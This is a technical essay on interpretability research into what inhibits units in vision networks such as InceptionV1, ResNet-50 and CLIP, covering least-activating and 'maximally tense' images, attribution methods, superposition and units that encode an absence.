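Results from other networks suggest why late-layer opposites would be hard to guess. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns whose presence lowers a unit's activation in three ImageNet classifiers, VGG19, ResNet-50 and the Vision Transformer ViT-B/16. For each channel in the last layer before classification, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each. In VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch and 0.94 with one of the channel's least activating patches.

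They repeated the test in the third block of each of the four stages of ResNet-50:

| Stage of ResNet-50 | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Second | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Third | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Fourth | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 |

The relative drop is large in the first and last stages and much smaller in between. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the middle stages mostly build features from what is present, while the final stage must also rule out alternatives. If InceptionV1 behaves similarly, inhibition is strong in the late layers, where people have trouble guessing the least activating image. The strength of the inhibition would then not determine how easily people can guess its cause.

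Part of the drop comes from how they measured it, though. The activation is an average over all positions and can be negative, so a patch with very low values lowers the average even if it has no effect on the response to the rest of the image. The same problem affects their count of channels with a statistically significant drop, which included all 512 in VGG19 and 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50. These figures show that nearly every channel has patches that take it well below its usual value, but not that those patches share a concept.

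The content of the patches is more informative. Hesse and colleagues picked channels in ResNet-50 that contribute strongly to a class and compared the patches at the two ends. The least activating patches often came from closely related classes. One channel that supports "Border Collie", for example, has patches of Leonbergers, another breed of dog, at its negative end. This makes sense for a classifier that has to tell so many breeds apart. Evidence against the nearest competitor is more useful than evidence against a car. (CLIP learned from captions, so its units need not follow this pattern.)

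Someone asked for the opposite of a Border Collie would be unlikely to choose another large dog. In Hamblin and colleagues' experiment, such a picture would look more like a second example of the positive end. An axis from one breed to another can be useful to the network even if people looking for a contrast in appearance or meaning can't find one.

It is unclear how common such axes are. Hesse and colleagues showed three channels, and for each they hand-picked three of the eight least activating patches to make the concept easier to see. For two of these channels they also published all eight patches, which contain several different concepts. So the negative end of a late unit can be as polysemantic as the positive end, with a few competing classes among other things that happen to inhibit the unit.

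## Opposed concepts on CLIP neurons

CLIP's late units respond to broader themes than a single dog breed, and some of their negative ends are also easier to name. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied the last convolutional layer of four CLIP models, mainly the ResNet RN50x4. A single neuron in that layer may respond to photographs of a person, drawings of them and images of their written name. In a sample of 50 neurons, the researchers judged 76% interpretable, 18% polysemantic with some interpretable parts, and 6% uninterpretable.

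Many of these neurons also fire weakly for related things. A Barack Obama neuron fires for Michelle Obama, and a morning neuron fires for breakfast. Goh and colleagues add that the stimuli that most inhibit these neurons could often be seen, "in a very abstract way, as their opposite". Nothing from the late layers of InceptionV1 supports such a strong claim. However, the claim takes up one sentence in a long article, and the detailed evidence comes from three neurons that team member Nick Cammarata studied by labelling images.

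The claim fits some neurons better than others. A neuron for words ending in "-ing" seems to respond roughly according to how many letters would have to change to reach "-ing", and a string very far from "-ing" is not its opposite in any interesting sense.

### Labelling images at every activation level

Cammarata had used the same method for a curve detector in InceptionV1. It estimates the conditional probability of a category given an activation level, meaning the share of images at that level that belong to the category.

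1. Divide the range between the neuron's most negative and most positive values into bands of equal width.
2. Run held-out images from CLIP's training distribution through the network until every band contains a fixed number of them. The extreme bands are so rare that filling them takes millions of images.
3. Have a person choose categories that stand out and sort the images into them, without seeing the activations.
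4. Calculate each category's share of each band.

Hiding the activations matters a great deal because a labeller who knew that an image came from the negative end might look for something opposite in it. Even with the activations hidden, the labeller chooses the categories with a hypothesis about the neuron in mind.

The resulting plot shows what each band contains, but not which band holds most of a category's images. Suppose a million images include 1,000 rainbow flags, of which 10 give strongly negative values and 990 give values near zero. If only 20 of the million images are strongly negative, flags make up half of that band. A reader could conclude from the plot that flags inhibit the neuron, although 99% of them don't. The other 990 flags would hardly show up among the hundreds of thousands of images near zero. To rule this out, a researcher has to start from the category and measure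 the activations of its images.

### The Donald Trump neuron

Goh and colleagues studied a neuron that responds to Donald Trump, the only person for whom they found a neuron in every CLIP model. They labelled about 650 images and measured the neuron's activation in standard deviations from zero. More than 90% of the images with activations above 30 standard deviations related to Trump. The neuron responds to photographs, caricatures and effigies of him, and to "Make America Great Again" hats.

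The most negative responses were to musicians such as Nicki Minaj and Eminem, video games such as Fortnite, civil rights activists such as Martin Luther King Jr., and LGBT symbols such as rainbow flags.

The labelled sample contained only four images related to black and gay rights, so the team searched Google Images for "black rights" and "gay rights" and took ten of the top images for each term. Their activations fell roughly between −3 and −6 standard deviations. Easily recognizable symbols, such as rainbow flags and photographs of Martin Luther King Jr., gave −4 or lower, while a picture of several black teenagers raising their fists gave −2.5. Twenty images from one search engine is a small sample, but the team chose them without looking at their activations, so the result is good evidence that such images reliably inhibit the neuron.

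In another test, Goh and colleagues searched for photographs of eleven people "giving a speech at a microphone", kept those that showed the face clearly, and took the median activation for each person. Because the setting was similar for everyone, the differences should mostly reflect who was speaking. Their chart runs from Nelson Mandela and King at one end to Trump at the other. Nearest to Trump are Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, who both worked for him, followed by Hillary Clinton, who ran against him in 2016. If "opposite" meant a political opponent, Clinton should be near the other end.

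### The mental illness neuron

The evidence for an opposite looks stronger for a neuron that Goh and colleagues associate with mental illness. It responds to images of words such as "depression", "anxiety" and "lonely", to words about treatment such as "therapy", and to insults such as "psycho". Drugs and sad or stressed faces activate it more weakly. The images that give the most negative activations show exercise, sports and music events. Many other images with negative activations also show things people usually enjoy, such as pets and travel.

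Exercise and company are plausible opposites of depression and loneliness. But written words are prominent at the positive end, while the negative end consists of photographs of scenes, often with movement and crowds. Part of the inhibition could therefore come from how these photographs look rather than what they mean.

We can check this with an existing experiment. Goh and colleagues passed images of thousands of English words through the network to find the words that most activate each neuron, and the same run also gives the words that least activate it. Every image is black text on a white background, so if "concert", "marathon" and "joyful" are near the bottom of the list for this neuron, the difference in medium can't be the explanation.

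### Opposites, captions or common images

An opposition is easy to see after looking at the images. Someone who knows that rainbow flags inhibit the Trump neuron can readily explain why, but few people would have predicted that Fortnite also inhibits it. A fairer test would be to have judges match the names of 20 neurons to 20 unlabelled sets of least activating images. Someone guessing would get about one right. Hamblin and colleagues' participants had trouble with a similar task in the later layers of InceptionV1, but they were given example images instead of named concepts.

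A more mundane possibility is that the negative end simply contains common images. The web is full of sports, pets and holiday photographs, so these will turn up at any activation level where the neuron is indifferent to them. The base rate of each category, its share of the whole dataset, would settle the matter. If sports make up 12% of all images and 12% of the most negative ones, they tell us nothing about the neuron. If they make up 48% of the most negative ones, they are four times as common there as they should be. By Bayes' rule, a sports image is then also four times as likely as the average image to fall in that band:

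P(sports | very negative) / P(sports) = P(very negative | sports) / P(very negative)

A conditional-probability plot contains a rough estimate of the base rate. Activations are concentrated around zero, so the images in the bands near zero should resemble the dataset as a whole. The article's discussion of the mental illness neuron doesn't compare those bands with the negative end, so pets and travel may appear there only because they are common in the dataset. That explanation clearly fails for the rights images on the Trump neuron, because they were rare in the sample and images that the neuron ignored would have scored near zero instead of −4.

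A third explanation is that the negative end reflects which things web captions rarely mention together. A photograph of King addressing a crowd may show a podium, a microphone and placards, as a photograph of a Trump rally does, but its caption seldom mentions Trump. Negative weights from features specific to King would help CLIP avoid matching the photograph with a caption about Trump. The same reasoning would explain why Leonbergers inhibit a unit that supports "Border Collie" in an ImageNet classifier. It could also explain musicians, who appear on stage with microphones, but I find it hard to see how it would explain Fortnite.

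This explanation and the "opposite" reading both predict that the categories are overrepresented at the negative end, so base rates for single categories cannot distinguish them. Base rates for pairs of categories might distinguish them. Suppose 1% of captions mention Trump and 0.2% mention rainbow flags. If the two were independent, 20 captions in a million would mention both. If only 5 do, the pair occurs at a quarter of the rate expected by chance.

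A researcher could calculate this ratio for many categories and check whether the neuron's activation follows it. True opposites often have a high ratio because people mention them together, as with "hot" and "cold" or the two candidates in an election. If the "opposite" reading is right, an opposite should give a lower activation than other categories with the same ratio. Clinton's position on the chart supports the caption explanation over the "opposite" reading, at least for the Trump neuron.

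A result from Goh and colleagues points weakly in the other direction. They compared the nearest neighbours of several words in an older, text-only model with their neighbours in CLIP, using images of the words. For "Jesus", the older model's list includes "Satan", while CLIP's contains only words such as "Christ", "Bible" and "Gospel". One word is very weak evidence, but CLIP may keep apart some opposites that a text-only model places close together.

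An opposite also differs from a negation. "Not depressed" applies to a photograph of a chair as much as to one of a concert, but only the concert could be the opposite of depression. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) proves that CLIP's shared space for images and text cannot represent negation accurately. The vector for "not x" should be far from images of x and close to images of everything else. If concepts are spread evenly in all directions, the best choice is the reversed image vector of x. But reversing two vectors leaves the angle between them unchanged, so "not chair" and "not penguin" are as far apart as "chair" and "penguin". They should be much closer, since almost every image fits both descriptions. The proof concerns CLIP's output rather than its neurons, but the same geometry applies to any direction, so reversing a concept's direction does not by itself represent the concept's absence.

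### The ReLU after the last block

The value of an inhibited neuron goes no further in CLIP's ResNets. A ReLU follows the addition at the end of every residual block, including the last one. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, work out what this last block passes on. An attention layer with several parallel parts, called heads, combines all positions in the image into one vector. The contribution of neuron n at position i through head h is

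attention weight × value of neuron n at position i × a fixed vector for n and h

The attention weight and the neuron's value depend on the image. Wherever the pre-activation is negative, the neuron contributes nothing, whether the image shows King, a rainbow flag or something that barely inhibits it. (The layer also adds a learned constant for each position, but this doesn't depend on what the image shows.)

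The ReLU acts on each position separately, so if a photograph shows Trump on one side and a rainbow flag on the other, the neuron can be active at some positions and off at others. The activations at the active positions still reach the output. CLIP can also represent the flag through other neurons. Goh and colleagues found one that responds to Pride flags and the word "LGBT".

The ReLU may also help explain why the negative range is so much shorter. Images of Trump go beyond +30 standard deviations, while the rights images reach about −6. When the neuron is below zero on a training image, the gradient through the ReLU is zero, so that image doesn't push the neuron any lower during training. Inhibition only has to be strong enough to outweigh whatever excites the neuron in the same image.

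A value of −5 is still unusual. In a normal distribution, about one image in 3.5 million would fall below it. The activations have thicker tails, which Goh and colleagues describe as roughly exponential. In a symmetric distribution with exponential tails and the same standard deviation, about one image in 2,400 would fall below −5.

### No optimized images for the negative end

These experiments used only real images. Goh and colleagues also synthesized images to maximize the activation of CLIP neurons, and OpenAI's announcement of the work describes feature visualization only as maximization. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) also optimized images to maximize feature activations in a CLIP Vision Transformer. Hesse and colleagues recommend minimizing the pre-activation, but their experiments used image classifiers. None of these works includes a negative visualization of a CLIP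 neuron.

Such an image could help separate King's face from the suit, the microphone and the grain of old film in a photograph, but it might be hard to make. Goh and colleagues had difficulty getting feature visualization to work on the largest CLIP models even for maximization, and a neuron that responds to faces, words and logos tends to produce a muddle of all three.

They dealt with the muddle by steering the image towards one theme at a time, a method they call faceted feature visualization. First they train a linear classifier, with weights w, to recognize a theme such as faces from the values g(x) of an early layer. If f is the part of the network from that layer to the neuron, they then maximize

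f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry. Multiplying each early value by its gradient gives an estimate of how much that value contributes to the neuron, so the second term rewards contributions from patterns typical of the theme. To make a negative version, a researcher would have to reverse the sign of f in both terms. If only the first term changed, the second would still reward faces that excite the neuron. With both reversed, the face version for the Trump neuron might show whose faces inhibit it most.

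### Signs in text descriptions

Several later studies describe parts of CLIP in words, based on how those parts affect its output. CLIP represents images and text in the same vector space, so a neuron's contribution to the image vector can be compared directly with the vectors of words. These studies use plus and minus signs, but a minus sign doesn't necessarily mark an opposite concept.

In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) calculated what neurons in Vision Transformers add to the output through later attention layers. They found that a single direction describes most of each neuron's effect. They approximated this direction as a sum of text vectors with positive or negative weights, using, for example, the 30,000 most common English words. Neuron 391 in layer 9 has positive weights for "woodworking", "cedar" and "heirloom"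 and a negative one for "swelling". When they used whole descriptions instead of words, the same neuron had a positive weight for a traditional wooden sled and a negative one for a syringe with a surgical mask.

Syringes are an odd opposite for sleds, but the method was not designed to find opposites. The weights describe how the neuron affects the output when it is active, not which images inhibit it. The algorithm also adds texts one at a time to reduce the remaining error, so a negative weight may only correct for something another text introduced. Bu and Gandelsman used the same procedure on a CLIP ResNet. For one neuron's contribution through one attention head, they found weights of +2.64 for "butterfly" and −1.17 for "roses". Perhaps the "butterfly" vector partly represents the flowers that butterflies sit on, and subtracting "roses" removes that part.

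Both studies rank individual images by the size of a neuron's effect and ignore its sign. Gandelsman and colleagues also select neurons for a class by the absolute value of their match with the class name. Ignoring the effect's sign loses little in a ResNet, because the values have already passed through a ReLU. In the Vision Transformers, which use GELU, an inhibited neuron can push the output slightly in the opposite direction, and a ranking by size cannot distinguish this from a weak positive push.

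In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) study the components of a sparse autoencoder rather than neurons, and name each component after its most activating images. They keep the sign of each component's attribution for each image. The attribution is the match between the image and a text, minus the match with that component set to zero, and they estimate it from the gradient. If it is negative, the image would match the text better without the component.

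A concept can have a negative attribution without being opposed to the text, because CLIP measures the match by cosine similarity, and anything in the picture that the text doesn't describe turns the image vector away from the text. Suppose "butterfly" points along (1, 0) and a photograph of a butterfly on a fence has the vector (1, 1), where the second number represents the fence. The cosine is 0.71, and without the fence it would be 1. The fence therefore has an attribution of −0.29, although its direction is perpendicular to "butterfly".

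A component that is off has an attribution of zero, so attributions on an image of Trump cannot show that the absence of rainbow flags matters. Hesse and colleagues address this problem in classifiers by computing the attribution for one class on images of other classes, where the inhibiting patterns are present. For the Trump neuron, a researcher would attribute its pre-activation on photographs of rainbow flags to units in earlier layers. Hesse and colleagues warn that negative attributions can be noise, so the researcher would then have to switch off the units with the largest negative contributions and check whether the neuron's value rises. If these units detect bands of bright colour, the inhibition is much less abstract than an "opposite" concept, though the abstract reading becomes more plausible if they also respond to the written word "Pride".

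## What inhibition does when excitation is also present

A ReLU discards the size of a negative value, so training does not reward pushing a unit far below zero. Yet half of the weights in a typical deep network are negative, according to *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds*, a conference abstract by Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2024).

*Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* resolves this by looking at images that also contain patterns that excite the unit. If the exciting patterns in a photograph contribute 3 to a unit's value and the inhibiting ones contribute −3.5, the ReLU outputs 0 instead of 3, which changes the input to every later layer that uses the unit. The paper calls images that strongly both excite and inhibit the same unit "maximally tense".

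### A negative weight that changes the output

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show the effect:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

| Input | h₁ | h₂ | Excitation of y | Inhibition of y | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is on, a function known as XOR. The second hidden unit fires only when both inputs are on, and its negative weight cancels the first unit's contribution. Without that weight, y would be 2 for (1, 1), higher than for the inputs it is supposed to detect. The output is 0 for both (0, 0) and (1, 1), but only for (1, 1) is it 0 because inhibition cancels excitation.

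If each input can go up to 2, minimizing y leads to (2, 2), where y is −2. Each pattern excites the unit alone, but their combination inhibits it, so a negative visualization would show both patterns at full strength. Someone looking for a concept opposed to x₁ would find x₁ itself.

A ReLU network needs at least one negative weight to compute XOR. Wang, Powell and colleagues (2022) prove this for every nonlinearity that never decreases in *Why do networks have inhibitory/negative connections?* If no weight is negative, raising an input can never lower any later value, and the biases don't help because they are the same for every input. The output for (1, 1) is therefore at least as high as the output for (1, 0). XOR requires 0 for (1, 1) and 1 for (1, 0), so the network must be wrong by at least 0.5 on one of them. By the same argument, a network without negative weights can't have a unit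 whose preferred inputs form a closed region, such as one that fires for a moderate amount of red and green but not for more of either.

The theorem is weaker than it may look, though. It doesn't cover GELU, which decreases as its input rises towards −0.75. It also requires subtraction only somewhere in the network, not in every layer. If an earlier layer supplies both x and 1 − x for each input, positive weights are enough from there on:

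y = ReLU(x₁ + (1 − x₂) − 1) + ReLU((1 − x₁) + x₂ − 1)

The paired Gabor filters in the first layer of InceptionV1 provide something similar. So the theorem explains why a network needs some inhibition, but not why it has so much.

### Inhibitory circuits in InceptionV1

Researchers reading the weights of InceptionV1 had already found inhibition that cancels unwanted excitation. The most elaborate example is the dog head circuit in *Zoom In*. Over three layers, the network keeps separate pathways for heads facing left and heads facing right, and each pathway inhibits the other at every step. Later units respond to heads facing either way. *Zoom In* notes that the circuit has "some XOR like properties" and describes it as a surprising result of training, because the network could have detected eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement instead. A dog looking straight at the camera would probably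 both excite and inhibit units in both pathways.

A simpler circuit shows what inhibition can do that a bias can't. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen units in mixed3a that fire where fine detail on one side meets a smooth or blurred area on the other, as at the edge of an object in front of an out-of-focus background. Their inputs fall into two groups, one for fine detail (high frequencies) and one for smooth areas (low frequencies). Wherever one group excites the unit, the other inhibits it. In a stripped-down version, with F for fine detail and S for smoothness on each side, this gives

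z = F(left) − F(right) + S(right) − S(left)

Detail on the left and smoothness on the right, each with strength 1, give z = 2. Detail on both sides gives 1 − 1 = 0, so a photograph filled with grass or gravel is tense for this unit. A second unit, without the two negative weights, could also reject the uniform texture if it had a bias of −1. It would score 2 − 1 = 1 for the boundary and 1 − 1 = 0 for the texture. But if the texture had twice the contrast, the second unit would wrongly score 2 − 1 = 1. The unit with negative weights would still score 2 − 2 = 0, because its inhibition grows with the excitation, whereas a bias is fixed.

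These detectors in turn inhibit some units in mixed3b. For unit 314, which detects double boundaries, strong inhibition from a high-low frequency detector marks where the object should continue without a break.

*Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) describes several similar circuits. A colour difference between the two sides of a line excites a line detector, and a colour change along the line inhibits it. In units that detect a human beside an animal, human detectors excite one side and inhibit the other, while dog detectors mostly do the reverse. So the excitation and inhibition from two people side by side would partly cancel out.

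The article also compares colour units at different depths. In early layers, very different hues inhibit each other. In later layers, where those hues are already separated, inhibition comes mainly from similar hues. This fits Hesse and colleagues' finding of related dog breeds at the negative end of late ResNet-50 units. However, the hue circuit is only an illustration, because the units selected for it have unusually simple weights.

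To check their reading of the curve detectors, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, set the weights of a network by hand, following the algorithm they had found in InceptionV1. The hand-set network's responses to synthetic curves approximated those of the original across a range of radii and orientations. This supports the algorithm as a whole but doesn't isolate the role of inhibition. A researcher could test that role by setting the negative weights to zero and seeing which wrong images begin to excite the units.

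The 2024 conference abstract reports experiments of this type, which it calls "virtual lesioning". It presents the results as support for the theory that inhibition surrounds a feature and keeps the unit's excitatory response selective, but gives no effect sizes. According to the abstract, the usual account of a network, in which curves make an eye and eyes and ears make a rabbit, is incomplete because it leaves out everything that stops the rabbit detector from firing for other things.

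### Measuring both influences on one image

A negative weight has an effect only on images that activate the unit it comes from. To see what happens on a particular image, Hamblin and colleagues estimate the contribution of each earlier unit by multiplying its activation by a gradient:

aᵢ = hᵢ × ∂z/∂hᵢ

Here z is the pre-activation of the unit under study and hᵢ is the value of one earlier unit at one position. They then add up the positive and negative attributions separately:

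P = sum of all positive aᵢ

N = sum of all negative aᵢ

If the earlier layer feeds directly into the unit, each gradient is a weight, and P + N equals z minus the bias. For the input (1, 1) in the XOR network, P is 2 and N is −2.

In InceptionV1, the path from one named layer to the next often passes through a small intermediate convolution with its own ReLU. Olah and colleagues calculated their published weights by multiplying the two convolutions together, which leaves out this ReLU. A gradient includes the ReLU's effect on each image, because no gradient flows through an intermediate unit that is off.

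The sums are useful only if they account for the unit's behaviour, so Hamblin and colleagues test whether P + N follows z from image to image. The test fails when they compute attributions all the way back to the pixels. The XOR network shows how this can happen. With both hidden units on, the output simplifies to

y = (x₁ + x₂) − 2(x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 2 − x₁ − x₂

Each input now has a gradient of −1, so at (1, 1) the attributions are −1 and −1. They sum to −2, although y is 0. The difference of 2 comes from the bias inside h₂, which is not attributed to any input. P has also dropped to zero. Each input excites y through h₁ and inhibits it through h₂, but the gradient contains only the net effect, so the attributions no longer show the tension. Measuring it requires a layer close enough to y that the excitation and inhibition are still on separate units.

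The test also fails in networks with batch normalization, which subtracts a stored mean from each channel and divides by a stored standard deviation. If a channel has a value of 5, a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, the next step receives 1, but gradient times activation gives 5. The failure probably comes from later ReLUs, which let this error of 4 through on some images and block it on others. If the error were constant, the sums would still follow z. The original InceptionV1 has no batch normalization, so it is convenient for this method. CLIP's ResNets do have it, so anyone looking for images that are tense for the Trump neuron would have to deal with this problem first.

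### Tense images for a curve detector

Hamblin and colleagues apply the method to unit 379 of mixed3b, the curve detector whose image crops Cammarata labelled. To find tense images, they consider only those that leave the unit between zero and half a standard deviation below it. P + N is nearly constant within such a narrow band, so an image with a very high P must also have a very negative N. This gives a fourth kind of image to set beside the most activating, least activating and neutral ones:

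| Kind of image | Excitation | Inhibition | Pre-activation | ReLU output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most activating | Strong | Weak | Far above zero | High |
| Least activating | Weak | Strong | Far below zero | 0 |
| Neutral | Weak | Weak | Near zero | 0 or close to it |
| Tense | Strong | Strong | Just below zero | 0 |

If we could switch off all the inhibition, the unit's activation would hardly change on a neutral image, and on a least activating image it would rise to near zero, because the image contains little that excites the unit. Only the tense images would make the unit fire strongly. The least activating images therefore show which patterns can inhibit the unit most, and the tense images show where inhibition affects the rest of the network.

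Sorting images by activation would not reveal this group. Most of Cammarata's crops with activations near zero contained straight lines or no arcs, and a tense image among them would have looked like an exception.

In some of the tense images for unit 379, excitation and inhibition come from different places, so the receptive field contains a curve that fits the unit and something else that doesn't. In others, both come from the same place. This can happen because several earlier units cover each location, and their weights to unit 379 can have opposite signs. *Curve Detectors* also found that the curve detectors in mixed3a respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way. A single curve with the wrong orientation could therefore excite unit 379 a little through one early detector while inhibiting it through another.

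### Attribution inversion and the attribution atlas

A heat map of attributions over the photograph can separate influences that come from different places, but not those from the same place. Attribution inversion separates them by turning each into a picture. The researcher takes an earlier layer's attributions for one photograph, keeps only the positive ones, and optimizes a new image to reproduce that pattern in the layer. This image shows what excites the unit in the photograph. A second image, made from the negative attributions, shows what inhibits it. (The layer's values can't fall below zero after a ReLU, so what matters for the second image is the size of the negative attributions.)

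The second image from attribution inversion shows only what inhibited the unit in a given photograph. A negative visualization is less specific because it shows the most inhibiting pattern the optimizer can find, which may be absent from that photograph.

Inverting photographs one by one doesn't show how many different things inhibit a unit, so Hamblin and colleagues adapt the activation atlas, the map of unit combinations in InceptionV1, to give an overview. Their attribution atlas maps the different ways images excite or inhibit a single unit, and synthesized images show what each region represents.

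The negative visualization of unit 9 in mixed3b suggests that low frequencies inhibit the unit, but it doesn't show when this inhibition changes the unit's output. A photograph of a clear sky would leave the unit at zero with or without the inhibition, provided nothing in the sky excites it. Smoothness affects the output only when it appears next to a pattern that excites the unit, perhaps as a blurred background. In ordinary photographs, most of the inhibition may come from something else, even if that never drives the unit quite as low as a smooth image does. Unlike a single minimized image, an atlas can show such alternatives.

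### Superposition can look like tension

A high P and a very negative N don't always mean that an image contains one pattern that excites the unit and another that inhibits it. Suppose a layer has two units and stores two features, A and B. Feature A activates only the first unit, giving (1, 0), while B activates both, giving (1, 1). A later unit that should detect A and ignore B can use the weights 1 and −1:

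A: 1 × 1 − 1 × 0 = 1

B: 1 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 0

An image with a strong B has large attributions of both signs, so it is tense by the definition, even though it contains nothing that resembles A or opposes it. B is irrelevant to the later unit and produces attributions of both signs only because it shares a unit with A. The negative weight is still useful, since without it B would set off the detector. But a researcher using attribution inversion might misinterpret the image and look for two concepts where there is one.

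Hamblin and colleagues found that superposition produces such opposing attributions in small networks that compute absolute values and XOR. Absolute value makes a good comparison because it doesn't need inhibition at the output:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

If a network has two hidden units for every input, both output weights are positive and it doesn't need to subtract anything. If it has fewer, several inputs must share hidden units, and the network needs negative weights to limit the interference between them. XOR needs a negative weight even when it has hidden units of its own. Large attributions of both signs can therefore come from limiting interference or from the computation itself, and we can't tell which from their size alone.

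This seems to be a serious problem in deep layers. Hamblin and colleagues checked whether each unit has its own tense images and found that in deeper layers the same images appear tense for many units. A photograph of a half-hidden dog might be tense for a few dog detectors, but it is hard to see why it would be tense for units that detect cars, flowers and text.

For example, suppose an image activates 400 earlier units with a value of 1 each, and a later unit has weights of 0.1 and −0.1 in random order. About half the weights are positive, so P is about 20 and N about −20. P + N has a standard deviation of only 2 across such units, so the image is tense for nearly all of them. An image that activates the earlier layer twice as strongly appears twice as tense, whatever it shows. To correct for this, a researcher could divide an image's P for one unit by its average P across all units in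 the later layer. An image whose P is still unusually high for a unit after this correction would be a better candidate for real inhibition.

Weights have the same problem. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) point out in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that when features overlap in two successive layers, the connections between them must overlap too. Some of the resulting weights are essentially noise, and they increase the network's errors or at least do nothing to reduce them. In the simplest model, a layer of 20 units has to store 100 features and reproduce each one, so every connection between two different features is interference. When the model was trained twice from different random starts, the useful weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in the two runs were unrelated. In a more realistic version, useful and interference weights overlapped in size,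 so size alone could not tell them apart. Olah, Turner and Conerly suspect the same overlap exists in real models, but they describe their results as very preliminary.

One of their variants has two sets of features that never occur together, and some of the weights between the sets are very large and negative. The ReLU probably explains these weights. When a feature from the first set is active, every feature in the second set should be zero. A large positive weight between them would cause an error, but a large negative one would not, because the ReLU sets the negative result to zero. Training therefore doesn't correct it. If the same thing happens in vision networks, some negative visualizations show patterns that a unit suppresses only because training never penalized the negative weights, not because suppressing them was useful.

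One way to tell the difference is to compare separately trained networks. Units similar to the high-low frequency detectors appear in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet. In AlexNet, InceptionV3 and the ResNet, the detectors also combine the same two groups of inputs, with almost mirror-image patterns of excitation and inhibition. Noise from superposition would be unlikely to recur so regularly in networks with different architectures.

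Research on connections has since moved from single units to learned features. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) finds concepts with a sparse model trained on the activations of vision transformers, then reads the circuits between these concepts from the weights. This should reduce the confusion caused by polysemantic units, which respond to several things. It doesn't necessarily remove interference from the connections, and *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* still treats superposition as a central obstacle to reading weights directly. A negative connection between two cleanly identified concepts would be stronger evidence of inhibition than one between two polysemantic units, but a researcher would still need to remove the connection and see what changes.

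### Units that encode an absence

Hesse and colleagues ask what inhibition allows a unit to represent. They define a unit as encoding the absence of a concept B in a given image if adding B would lower the unit's value. A unit will do this if it has a negative weight from a unit that detects B and positive input that keeps it active when B is missing. If the positive input comes from another concept, A, the unit computes "A and not B". If it comes from the bias, the unit can fire for anything without B. The black-and-white detector in mixed3a must be close to this second type, because it has almost no large positive weights.

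When applied to pre-activations, the definition also counts drops that don't change the ReLU's output, such as one from −1 to −3. The useful cases are again those where something also excites the unit.

The first example is a small hand-built network that models motion detection in fruit flies. It receives two video frames and subtracts leftward motion from rightward motion. The most activating patch shows only rightward motion, so it does not reveal the subtraction. The least activating patch shows leftward motion, so in this case the negative end contains the opposite of the positive end. A second output averages the two directions with positive weights, and its lowest value is zero because nothing inhibits it.

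Hesse and colleagues trained a tiny network to decide whether an image contained a green pixel among 8 to 12 red, blue or purple ones. The output for "no green" had a positive weight from the detector of the other colours and a negative weight from the green detector, as the construction requires. But training also gave the output for "green" a negative weight from the detector of the other colours, although these colours occurred equally often in both classes. A pattern can therefore lower an output's value without being informative about the task.

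Absence in this causal sense is also different from a statistical "not", because a concept that rarely coincides with a unit's activation does not necessarily inhibit the unit. Compositional explanations (Mu and Andreas, 2020) describe a unit with logical formulas such as "water and not blue", based on where its activations overlap with labelled regions of images. Hesse and colleagues repeated their patch-pasting test with patches of the negated concepts. In VGG19 the average value was 2.51, compared with 2.53 for random patches, and in ResNet-50 the two were equal to two decimal places.

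To test whether suppressing a channel changes the prediction, Hesse and colleagues took every validation image that ResNet-50 classified correctly and found the channel that contributed most to the decision. They then pasted that channel's eight least activating patches along the border of the image. The prediction changed in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches. Most of these changes occurred because the patches also excited other units. A patch showing another breed of dog, for example, is positive evidence for that breed. When they prevented every unit from rising above its original value, so that the patches could only suppress, the prediction changed in 8.2% of cases, compared with 3.5% for random patches. Beyond the random baseline, inhibition alone changed about one prediction in twenty. The true figure may be higher, because they chose patches to suppress only one channel.

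In an experiment on photographs of skin lesions, Hesse and colleagues added a colourful patch to every benign training image and to no malignant one, so a network could learn either that a patch means "benign" or that a missing patch means "malignant". Ordinary debiasing penalizes attributions to the patch for the correct class. This removes the first shortcut but can leave the second intact, because the malignant images contain no patch to attribute anything to. Hesse and colleagues also penalized attributions to the patch for "malignant" in benign images, where its inhibiting effect is visible.

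| Training | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, patch added | Average without any patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 99% | 0% | 51% |
| Ordinary debiasing | 88% | 17% | 77% |
| Both penalties | 88% | 43% | 81% |

The last column averages the accuracy on benign and malignant images. With both penalties, this average matches the 81% of a network trained without the bias, and Hesse and colleagues conclude that their method removes the bias. That conclusion looks too generous given the middle column, where adding a patch to a malignant image still reduces the accuracy from 88% to 43%. The patch therefore still inhibits the "malignant" output quite strongly. Images without patches don't trigger this inhibition, so the accuracy on them can't reveal it.

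## One signed feature or two one-sided features

Suppose a direction in some layer has a high value on photographs of wheels and a very negative one on photographs of eyes. It might represent a single property that runs from one extreme to the other, like temperature, or two unrelated features that share the direction to save space. Either case could produce the same most and least activating images.

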